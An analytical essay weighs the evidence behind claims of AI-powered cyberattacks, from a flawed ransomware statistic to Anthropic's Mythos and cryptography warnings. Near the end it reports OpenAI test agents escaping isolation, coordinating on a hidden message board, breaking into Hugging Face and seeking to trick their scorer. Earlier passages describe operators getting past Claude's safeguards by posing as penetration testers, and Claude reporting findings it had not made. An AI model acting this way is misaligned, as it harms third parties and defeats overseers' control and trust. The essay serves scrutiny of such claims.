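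The paper never defines an AI-driven attack. It decides which gangs used AI and counts every attack by those gangs as AI-driven, without looking for traces of AI in each incident. Its tables show this calculation.

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
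| ALPHV | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes |
| All ten | 2,811 | 2,272 |

The 2,811 "recorded" incidents are only these ten gangs' attacks in 2024, though a reader would assume they include all ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. The 80.83% is therefore the share of those attacks that eight of the ten gangs carried out, and it would be the same if none of the eight had used AI. Siegel and colleagues also described all ten gangs as "AI-associated", so their own method should have produced 100%.

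Their evidence that the eight gangs used AI was thin. For several gangs they cited CISA advisories, but *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reported that none of those advisories mention AI. For Akira, they supported a claim about 2024 with a web page whose title forecast that the gang would launch AI-driven attacks in 2025. They even gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

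Few people noticed at first. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) assured security professionals that the statistic "isn't theoretical". In late October, Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and denied that almost all of them used AI. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, said that many of the gangs he tracked for a living did not use it. He inferred that the paper had counted any gang known to use AI "for anything in any capacity".

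Hutchins also objected that some of the gangs had disbanded before 2023. Maze and Conti had, but Siegel and colleagues used them only to illustrate what AI ransomware can do and did not count them, so the objection does not affect the 80.83% figure.

Safe Security also had an interest in the result, because it stood to gain from the advice. The cover gives its employees' job titles, but the text doesn't mention this interest. One recommendation was to use AI to quantify cyber risk, and the supporting reference was a post on Safe Security's website about how its product does this.

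MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), a notice in its place said that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Most readers had thought the paper measured AI use in ransomware, but Siegel replied that the main points were that this use was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare now.

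A year later, CBS News ran a similar number under the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The security firm Semperis had surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals, and 84% of the victims in the survey reported that criminals had used AI against them. This is better evidence than the MIT figure, since these respondents had at least experienced an attack. But 84% is a share of surveyed victims, not of attacks, and victims usually can't see how the attacker worked.

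Even an accurate count of attacks "linked to AI" would now be of little use. In *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott, 2026), Google's researchers say that every attacker probably uses AI "in some capacity". If so, the count would include nearly all attacks, whether a gang asked a chatbot to correct its spelling or let an agent run the whole break-in.

### PromptLock

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. PromptLock contained written instructions that it sent to a freely downloadable language model, which wrote the code to search, copy and encrypt the victim's files during the attack, whereas ordinary ransomware already contains the code that does the damage. Because the model could write different code each time, a fingerprint of one version might not help to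 recognise the next.

ESET had found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. The company said the program looked like a proof of concept and that it had not seen anyone use it in an attack. In early September, researchers at New York University explained that they had written PromptLock as an experiment and uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and ESET corrected its account.

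ESET's technical description of PromptLock was right, and anyone could check it by examining the file. But nobody could tell from the file who had made it or whether they had attacked anyone. People mistook a claim about a test for a claim about real-world use. As with the toothbrushes, there was no record of a victim.

ESET had also identified a real trend. In November 2025 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were using AI-enabled malware "in active operations", including tools that change their behaviour while they run. Another claimed first came in July 2026, when the security company Sysdig described an operation it called JADEPUFFER. According to *Voici JADEPUFFER, le ransomware qui n'a plus besoin d'humain* (Baba Aissa, 2026), Sysdig said that an AI had carried out a ransomware attack alone, from the first reconnaissance to the encryption. Sysdig's claim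 went much further than ESET's because it described an attack, not only a program.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The most disputed claim is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025. Anthropic said that in mid-September it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work.

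The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They got around its safeguards by dividing the attack into small tasks and presenting them as penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to try to break into its own systems. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits and collected passwords. The human operators chose the targets and decided when to take data out. The attack succeeded against only a minority of the 30 targets. Claude also reported discoveries it had not made and passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check its findings.

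Security workers complained that they could do nothing with the report. According to the technology news site The Stack, Anthropic published no indicators of compromise and named none of the hacking tools that Claude had used. A specialist who writes as "djnn" said that a threat report, a published account of attackers' activity that a company or agency has seen, is supposed to help others find the same attacker. A hospital technician reading Anthropic's report would not have known what to search for. The Stack contrasted it with the security firm Volexity's report a month earlier on another group with suspected links to China, which did include indicators.

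Others doubted Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people "with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released open models, so LeCun had an interest too. The Stack also recalled that Anthropic's security chief had made a bold claim in 2024 about an earlier model's ability to find flaws, then backed away from it when a researcher showed that the model seemed to have made up both the flaw and the fix.

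Academics mostly accepted that the attack had happened but argued about what percentage of it the AI had carried out. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought that Anthropic had probably overstated Claude's autonomy but that some details "ring true", including the invented findings and the low success rate. Anthropic would have had little reason to include either if it only wanted to advertise its model. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but found it frightening that the AI had largely coordinated them. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen saw advanced automation under human direction, and thought existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiency.

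Mitrokotsa's point matters most, because "80 to 90%" is the share of the work AI did, which doesn't show how much AI added. If an intrusion takes 1,000 commands and Claude issues 900 of them, Claude has done 90% of the work. But a 1990s scanning program that checks 10,000 addresses after one keystroke has done more than 99.9% of the work, and nobody would call that an autonomous attack. Measuring what Claude added would require knowing how many of the 30 organisations the same people could have attacked in the same weeks with ordinary tools.

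Anthropic's private sharing of intelligence may well protect the likely victims, but it doesn't let outsiders check the company's account. Later evidence has made that account more believable, though it doesn't establish the number of targets or the 80 to 90% figure. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that the method had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, and other companies have since reported attacks that agents largely ran. In 2025 Anthropic had "high confidence" that the campaign's sponsors were Chinese and state-backed, but it now calls them "suspected". That may only be a change of house style, since it uses the word for most groups in the newer report.

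### The reports of September 2026

Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The most serious cases involve four kinds of attacker:

- A Russian-speaking espionage operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware, and rebuilt it until they had not.
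- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money, broke into one software provider and used it to take data from about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says that agents did nearly all the work.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran a research programme around the clock, which in one month produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment.
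- A lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked political parties and media organisations, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

Outsiders can check more of this than they could in November 2025. Anthropic names several pieces of malware and lists indicators of compromise, including network addresses that attackers used. The hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, so the WordPress developers can test whether the flaw exists. Microsoft had also published a report in July 2026 on the method that the Russian operator used to steal data from hotel guests over the hotels' wifi. That report is independent evidence that somebody was using this method, but not of how much Claude helped.

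The victims remain anonymous ("an airline", "an energy company"), and nobody outside Anthropic can read the conversations with Claude. Anthropic also warns that these are its most notable cases, not typical ones, so they can't show how common such attacks are. None of these attackers used the more capable Mythos, so the cases are a poor guide to what criminals could do with it.

Anthropic tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of the attacks. It reports that one break-in went from a stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. This is fast, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the same gang's break-ins took before it had Claude. Its statement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people "even just a year ago" is a reasonable expert estimate, but nobody measured it.

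The Russian case is the best evidence that AI changes what attackers can do. Defenders have long relied on detecting malware once and then blocking it everywhere, which forces its makers to write something new. If agents do the rewriting, attackers need less effort and defenders need more. Anthropic says that attackers can now, "at least in theory", move faster than defenders can respond. The critics' demand for indicators is also weaker, because fingerprints go out of date even sooner when malware rebuilds itself.

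Google, which published its own report two days before Anthropic, is better placed to check such claims. It runs a major AI model, Gemini, and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, so it can sometimes see both sides of an attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case Mandiant investigated. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared instructions to set up a group of agents. The agents stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems without an operator. The investigators worked from the victim's side and found the attacker's instructions to the AI, which is much stronger evidence than a percentage.

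Google's headlines are less helpful. In November 2025 it announced "a new operational phase" of AI abuse. In May its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described use on an "industrial scale". In September it published *From Prompting to Autonomy*, and in a November report it said that attacks by agents had crossed "a significant threshold". That makes four turning points in just over a year. Models improved quickly in that time, so each may have been real, but a hospital manager who read only the titles could not have told which mattered. Google announced the last report in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which also promotes its own AI defence product.

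### Why investigators may not see the AI

The companies that investigate break-ins describe a less alarming situation. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, told the Financial Times in November 2026 that AI had run none of the extortion cases it tracked. But Marchive (2026) had written in September, in *Ransomware & IA : l'union tant attendue est avérée*, that extortion gangs were now using AI both to exploit stolen data and to conduct attacks. At the end of November, Marchive added Rhysida to a growing list of ransomware brands with at least one affiliate who attacks with AI.

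Marchive and Orange could both be right. A brand may have dozens of affiliates, criminals who rent a gang's software, and one affiliate using AI is enough to put the whole brand on Marchive's list. Orange spoke of attacks that AI had *run*, a much higher standard than attacks it helped with.

But investigators may also miss AI that attackers did use, and a ransomware attack on British schools shows why. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, published by the security company Bitdefender in November 2026, Baciu concluded, mostly from the timing of commands, that a person and an AI agent had shared the work. On 13 September the attacker ran a command that failed, ran it again 41 seconds later, changed one part of it 49 seconds after that, and 47 seconds later replaced it with a command for a different tool. Someone typing by hand would probably have needed longer to replace the whole command than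 to change one part. Over nine retries the delay was always between 40 and 101 seconds, however large the change, while new tasks began minutes apart. Baciu suggested that a person chose each task and a model handled the retries.

The attacker also tried to reach the schools' backup software with a port and login method that did not match the software's manual, a mistake typical of a model writing from memory. All this is persuasive, but Baciu could not examine the attacker's computer, so he could not identify the model or rule out that a person was copying commands between a chatbot and the victim's network. Volexity likewise said in 2025 that no single piece of evidence can prove that an attacker used a language model. It relied on a combination of nonsensical decisions, the pace of the campaign and the variety of attacks.

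Few investigations look this closely at the seconds between commands, and several kinds of AI use would leave no trace even if they did:

- An attacker who uses a model to choose victims, write phishing emails or build malware does so before the break-in, on another computer.
- Agents can work with the tools already installed on the victim's machines, just as human attackers do. In an earlier Bitdefender study, 84% of serious attacks involved such tools, so finding them says nothing about who was giving the commands.
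- Counts of breaches usually classify the method. Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, the best known of them, sorts breaches by such things as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched flaws. A stolen password belongs in the same column whether a person or an agent typed it.
- Many counts of extortion come from the websites where gangs name their victims, which rarely describe how the gang got in.

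The AI companies miss cases too. Anthropic found that attackers steal customers' access keys partly to hide, because the activity then appears to be the customer's. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys.

A count of zero is stronger evidence when investigators are more likely to recognise an AI-run attack. Suppose a firm examines 100 cases, agents ran 30 of them, and investigators recognise an agent's work one time in five. The chance that they notice none is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. If agents ran 10 of the cases, the chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If agents ran 30 but investigators recognise only one in twenty, the chance is about 21%. A zero like Orange's is therefore fairly good evidence that agents do not run most extortion attacks, provided its investigators are reasonably good at spotting agents' work. It is weak evidence that agents run none, and the cases from Bitdefender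 and Mandiant suggest that they run some.

### What evidence would settle it

The easiest step would be for investigators to agree on categories before counting cases. Baciu distinguishes attacks in which a model wrote the malware, attacks in which people built the tools with AI's help, and attacks in which AI carries out the intrusion itself. Investigators could add a fourth category for cases they can't determine, and publish the number in each. A large fourth category would be embarrassing, but it would stop newspapers from treating a failure to see AI as proof that none was used.

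Researchers could then measure how well investigators tell agent attacks from human ones. They would stage 100 break-ins on test networks, half by people and half by agents, and give investigators only the victims' records. If investigators recognised 30 of the 50 agent attacks and wrongly blamed AI for 5 of the human ones, readers would know how far to trust their counts of real cases. The test would need repeating, since newer agents may make fewer of the mistakes that give them away.

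As a third step, a national agency such as the NCSC could confidentially compare the AI companies' records with the investigators' and publish how many attacks appear in both. This would have answered most of the doubts about the 2025 campaign without naming any of the 30 organisations.

None of these steps would show how much AI adds, which requires a comparison with attackers who lack it. Suppose gangs that adopt AI agents go from 10 victims a month to 25, while similar gangs without them go from 10 to 15. Attacks were growing anyway, so a fair estimate of AI's contribution is 10 extra victims a month rather than 15. That estimate would be too high if the adopters were already more ambitious.

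Account bans could provide some evidence of how much a gang relied on AI. When an AI company closes a gang's accounts on a known date, investigators could check whether its attacks become slower or rarer in the following weeks. If the attacks continue at the same pace, the gang either did not need the AI or found another supply, and the second explanation is hard to rule out because there is a market in stolen keys.

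## Claims about dangerous models when the evidence is withheld

Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign lacked the indicators of compromise that would have helped defenders. Publishing evidence that a model can find unknown flaws, however, would also reveal those flaws to attackers. A company that has such evidence may be right to withhold it, but a company with no evidence could also claim its findings were too dangerous to publish.

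### Telling the maker first

Security researchers had a compromise for this long before AI, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in the hospital's remote-access program tells only the maker while the maker writes a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives the usual deadline as 90 days. If the patch comes sooner, the finder publishes about 45 days after it, which gives hospitals time to install it. The delay avoids alerting attackers to the flaw before a patch exists, and the deadline pushes the maker to fix it instead of leaving it open for years to do more profitable work.

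Disclosure also lets outsiders check the finder's claim, though only months later. Once the details are public, other researchers can try to reproduce the flaw, and a finder who made it up will be embarrassed.

All this assumes that flaws arrive slowly enough for somebody to fix them. Volunteers maintain a lot of the open-source software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a lone volunteer working on one flaw at a time can patch six in 90 days. If a researcher with an AI model reports twenty at once, fourteen will still be unpatched at the 90-day deadline. The researcher must then either publish the unpatched flaws or keep them secret for longer, which means everyone else has to take the claim on trust for longer too.

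### What Anthropic claimed in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not plan to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave access to companies and open-source developers responsible for important software, so that they could fix it before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said the model had found "thousands" of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

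The technical evidence came from Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave many copies of the model a program and its source code, told each copy to look for a vulnerability in a different file, and had a final copy filter out the trivial reports. The oldest flaw they found, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine over the network. They also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that processes video, but doubted that anyone could turn it into a working attack. They could describe very few of the flaws because more than 99% had no patch yet.

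Carlini and colleagues gave a few examples and based their claim of "thousands" on a sample. Security contractors had examined 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if these results held for the rest, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

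A random sample of 198 would have been large enough to show that the true rate of exact agreement very probably lies between 85% and 93%. But this sample was apparently not random, because Anthropic sent contractors the most severe findings, which were the most urgent to report. That was sensible for the software's users, but reviewers may agree more easily about an obviously severe flaw than about a borderline one.

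The model's ability to write exploits was even harder to check. When Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of the browser's usual protections, including the sandbox that limits the damage from a successful attack. Researchers outside the programme couldn't repeat the test because they didn't have the model.

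### What the sceptics tested

Bruce Schneier, among the best-known critics, called the programme a publicity move in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He accepted that it was finding many flaws, some dangerous, but almost none had a patch, and he thought there was "something fishy" about the data. He also complained that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect said "trust us". The publicity charge resembles criti-hype, except that here the seller also sounded the alarm.

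The security firm AISLE tested whether smaller, cheaper models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had publicised. It showed them only the relevant pieces of code, and many recognised the problem. This is useful evidence that understanding such a flaw does not require the most advanced model. It doesn't show that the small models could have found the flaws, because AISLE had already picked out the code for them.

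Recognising a flaw in selected code is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, the small units that make up its code, and five contain a serious flaw. A small model recognises four of the five when shown them, but also wrongly flags about 10% of the sound functions. Run on the whole program, it would report four real flaws and about 1,000 false ones, and somebody would have to check them all. AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws, also had an interest in showing that the choice of model matters less than the system around it.

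Anthropic partly agreed with the sceptics. It told defenders that public models such as Opus 4.6 were already very good at finding flaws but much less effective at writing exploits. So Schneier and Anthropic disagreed less than it seemed about whether other models could find flaws. The gap in exploit writing matters more to the hospital, because criminals can't do much with a flaw they can't exploit.

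AISI, which tested Mythos independently, provided the best early evidence on that gap. By May, Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which an attacker must carry out a long series of steps. The ranges had no security staff watching for intruders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network. But earlier models had failed under the same easy conditions, so the comparison between models is fair even if the results overstate what all of them can do.

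Some of the other evidence in Anthropic's May report was less independent. Mythos did best on two new academic tests of exploit writing, but Anthropic had supported the development of both. The security firm XBOW called Mythos a "significant step up over all existing models" on XBOW's own test. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find two versions earlier. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but a tenfold increase is large, and Mozilla fixed the flaws in its own product.

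### What happened to the thousands of flaws

By 22 May, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside reviewers had started to check these, and the software's maintainers later gave their judgements too.

| When | Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Contractors hired by Anthropic | 198 reports | 89% had exactly the severity that Claude gave |
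| May 2026 | Mostly six outside security firms | 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical | 90.6% were real, 62.4% were high or critical |
| About five months after launch | Maintainers of the software | Published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated | 51.3% were high or critical, against 91.5% by Claude's rating |

In April the contractors mostly agreed with Claude about severity. In the two later results Claude rated many flaws as more severe than others did, and the gap was somewhat larger when the software's maintainers were the judges. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

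The last row comes from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for VulnCheck, a security firm that sells information about vulnerabilities. By then Anthropic had 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 had reached its public ledger. Of those, maintainers had fixed 202 and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. But Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws, more than twice as many as the ledger.

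Garrity thought the withdrawals cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of its checked findings were real. He pointed to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose lead developer received five findings from Mythos and confirmed one. That is fair evidence that some reports were bad, but the 245 withdrawals and two duplicates make up only 9% of the ledger, close to the share of false findings that the reviewers had already reported. More than 2,000 entries were still waiting for an answer. The early results probably contain too many rejections, because a maintainer can reject a false report in an afternoon, while a repair may take weeks. The final share of real flaws could still be well below 90%.

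Even so, Anthropic's claim of "thousands" has held up fairly well. If only half of the 6,202 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical were rated correctly, that still leaves more than 3,000. Reviewers had individually confirmed 1,094 by May. The more specific estimate of over a thousand *critical* flaws has much less public support.

Schneier was right that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and this was still true in the autumn. But the lack of patches is weak evidence about whether the flaws are real. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Given the results from AISI and Mozilla, Schneier was wrong, or at least incomplete, in claiming that Mythos was no better than its rivals.

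Anthropic also forecast that other companies would soon have equally capable models. About five months later, OpenAI confirmed that its model Astra had met the company's Critical threshold, which supports the forecast only as far as one trusts OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic's warning of a difficult transition is harder to judge. None of the attackers in its September misuse report had used Mythos, but Anthropic had kept the model from the public, so this doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

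The delay is risky because criminals may be able to discover the flaws independently. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic told them, so other people had presumably discovered those too. Anthropic promises to reveal details at most 135 days after it reports a flaw, but it had not yet reported about nine in ten of its findings, so the 135 days had not started for those.

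### Weaknesses in cryptography

A flaw in the mathematics behind encryption is even harder to disclose than a flaw in a program. Encrypted connections on the internet rely partly on problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. RSA, a common encryption method, depends on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers somebody multiplied together. A shortcut would immediately weaken every product that uses RSA, and no single maker could patch them all.

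When such results are harmless, companies can publish them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. As the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, outsiders can check the HAWK attack very easily by running the code against a smaller version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because it is only a speed-up. A computer-checkable proof would help, but human experts would still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

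The discoveries behind the warnings of December 2026 affect systems in use, but almost nothing about them is public. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive American government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. It mentioned "recent discoveries" by AI companies without saying what they were. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected reactions, including one from Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that it was a big deal but "we can't give you all the details yet". Also on 2 December, the NSA and two other government offices said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

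Anthropic accidentally made the confusion worse. Two days earlier, it had published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind the post-quantum methods. This was a separate issue, and outside cryptographers said the attack was not practical. So in one week the public heard that the old encryption was weakening and that the new encryption might have a problem. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Even so, cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in security companies soared, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

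On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings and strengthened their models' safeguards. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

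A "weakness" in encryption can be minor or severe. Experts estimate that breaking a common size of RSA key takes about 2¹¹² steps, or 5 × 10³³. A shortcut that cut the number of steps by a factor of a thousand would leave 5 × 10³⁰, which nobody could carry out. Cutting it by a factor of a trillion would leave 5 × 10²¹, which a large data centre could carry out. Both shortcuts fit the companies' description, and a hospital would want to know which is closer to the truth. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the danger is much nearer than "not an immediate threat" might suggest to a casual reader.

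The case for an early warning is unusually strong here, because the NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose a hospital takes three years to upgrade its encryption, and criminals or spies can break the old encryption ten years from now. Patient records sent during those three years will still be sensitive then, and upgrading can't protect copies already collected. But the hospital has no probability or date for such a break to plan with, and the organisations that know most have set different deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to new encryption by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. The NCSC still asks British organisations to move their most important systems by the end of 2030.

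### The reported request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the agency also wanted any further work left to a small team coordinating with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also wrote that the administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed. The joint statement announced no pause. On 8 December, the agency pushed back on these accounts (Maura Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Because the public cannot see the research, it has to weigh two news organisations' anonymous sources against the word of an agency that rarely explains itself.

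Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, had replied on 4 December to the idea of slowing down. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports telling governments and makers about dangerous discoveries before the public, but distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing discovery itself. She argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried for decades to break it and failed. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but these arguments don't depend on it.

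The disagreement depends on how soon others would find the same weaknesses. If rivals are years behind, a pause could give defenders time and leave less for spies to steal, and VandeHei reported that American intelligence officials feared theft by China. If rivals are months behind, a pause mainly delays the defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately at about the same time, which is some evidence that rivals are months behind. But the two companies may have been studying the same problems with similar methods, and a laboratory with weaker models could take much longer.

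### Substitutes for public evidence

Independent reviewers can examine a flaw in confidence and report whether it is real. Anthropic's six firms did this for more than a thousand flaws, and their results are good evidence that those flaws exist. But reviewers can't confirm findings they never saw, and the company that hires them chooses what to show them. In the cryptography case, the public reviewer was a government agency, the UK's NCSC. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Alexander Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who called the discovery "new" and "valid" but would not name the affected algorithms. The NCSC has expert mathematicians, so its confirmation is some evidence. But it learned of the discovery from its American partner, the NSA, and unless it repeated the work itself, its confirmation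 adds little to the NSA's.

When there are too many findings to review, auditing a random sample can show roughly what share are serious, as long as someone other than the company picks the sample. If an auditor drew 200 of Anthropic's 26,153 findings and reviewers confirmed 60% as serious, the true share would very probably be between 53% and 67%. This would cost far less than the 1,752 reviews Anthropic had already paid for by May. An audit can't show how well other models would have done on the same code.

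A company that publishes a hash of a file can later prove that it had the file at that time. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the file, and nobody can work back from it to the file or find a second file with the same hash. In April, Anthropic published 15 hashes of exploits and reports that it could not yet describe, and promised to publish the files later. Anyone can then recompute the hashes, and a match proves that Anthropic had exactly that file in April. Until then, the hashes prove nothing about the contents, and Anthropic admitted that the files "could be empty". Someone could also publish hashes of a hundred guesses and reveal only the ones that came true, so readers should count every hash whose file is never revealed as a failure.

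Fingerprints and audits would work better together. If Anthropic published a fingerprint for every finding, an auditor could pick 200 fingerprints at random and ask for the matching files in private. Anthropic could not invent or improve the findings after the draw, and attackers would learn nothing about the flaws.

A promise to publish by a certain date gives the warner something to lose, because people will notice if the warner misses it. The promise can't show that the claim is true today, and it works only if the date is fixed in advance. Anthropic's April promise allowed up to 135 days after each report, but Anthropic decides when to report. The December statement on cryptography gave no date for publishing the methods. It also included no fingerprint of the discoveries, although a fingerprint would have revealed nothing about them.

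A company's claim that it can break a type of cryptographic key can also be tested directly. Strangers could create new key pairs and share only the public keys, and the company could return the private keys without explaining how it found them. Success would be nearly conclusive, but the test only works for attacks that are practical to carry out, and every government would learn which keys to attack.

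The companies' behaviour is weaker evidence, but it is available now. Anthropic and OpenAI would be unlikely to bring forward an expensive upgrade by several years if they thought their discoveries were trivial. Outsiders will be able to check part of the upgrade by connecting to the companies' servers and seeing which encryption the servers accept. But progress in quantum computers was already a reason to upgrade, so we can't tell from the earlier date how much of the hurry is due to AI.

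## The September 2026 warning of a takeover of the internet

Anthropic and OpenAI kept the evidence for their cryptography warning secret. Three months earlier, Dario Amodei had issued a more frightening warning that started from an incident OpenAI had described publicly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 12 September 2026 of his "worry" that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". The swarm would use a persistent botnet, a lasting network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese column about the warning, his post sharing the essay had passed 70 million views by 15 September.

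Amodei worried that a swarm might be able to take over the internet by a certain time. A swarm could have that ability and never use it. Few headlines included these qualifications.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, chiefly an unreleased research model. It used weaker safeguards than in its public products to see what the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks got past the barriers meant to keep them apart, left messages for one another on an internal server, and reached the internet. Then they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data.

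The agents found the login details they used against Hugging Face on 10 July, but OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until 19 July. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much this mattered. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

OpenAI also let outsiders from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings from about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking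 incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Judging by their written reasoning, agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many already had the right answers by cheating and wrongly expected the scorer to reject those answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

Ciaran Martin complained that nobody with cybersecurity expertise had contributed to this report on a major security incident, and noted that METR advertised for a forensics analyst afterwards. According to beSpacific (2026), a blog that reprinted the start of the report, three people investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not the safeguards or the extent of the break-in.

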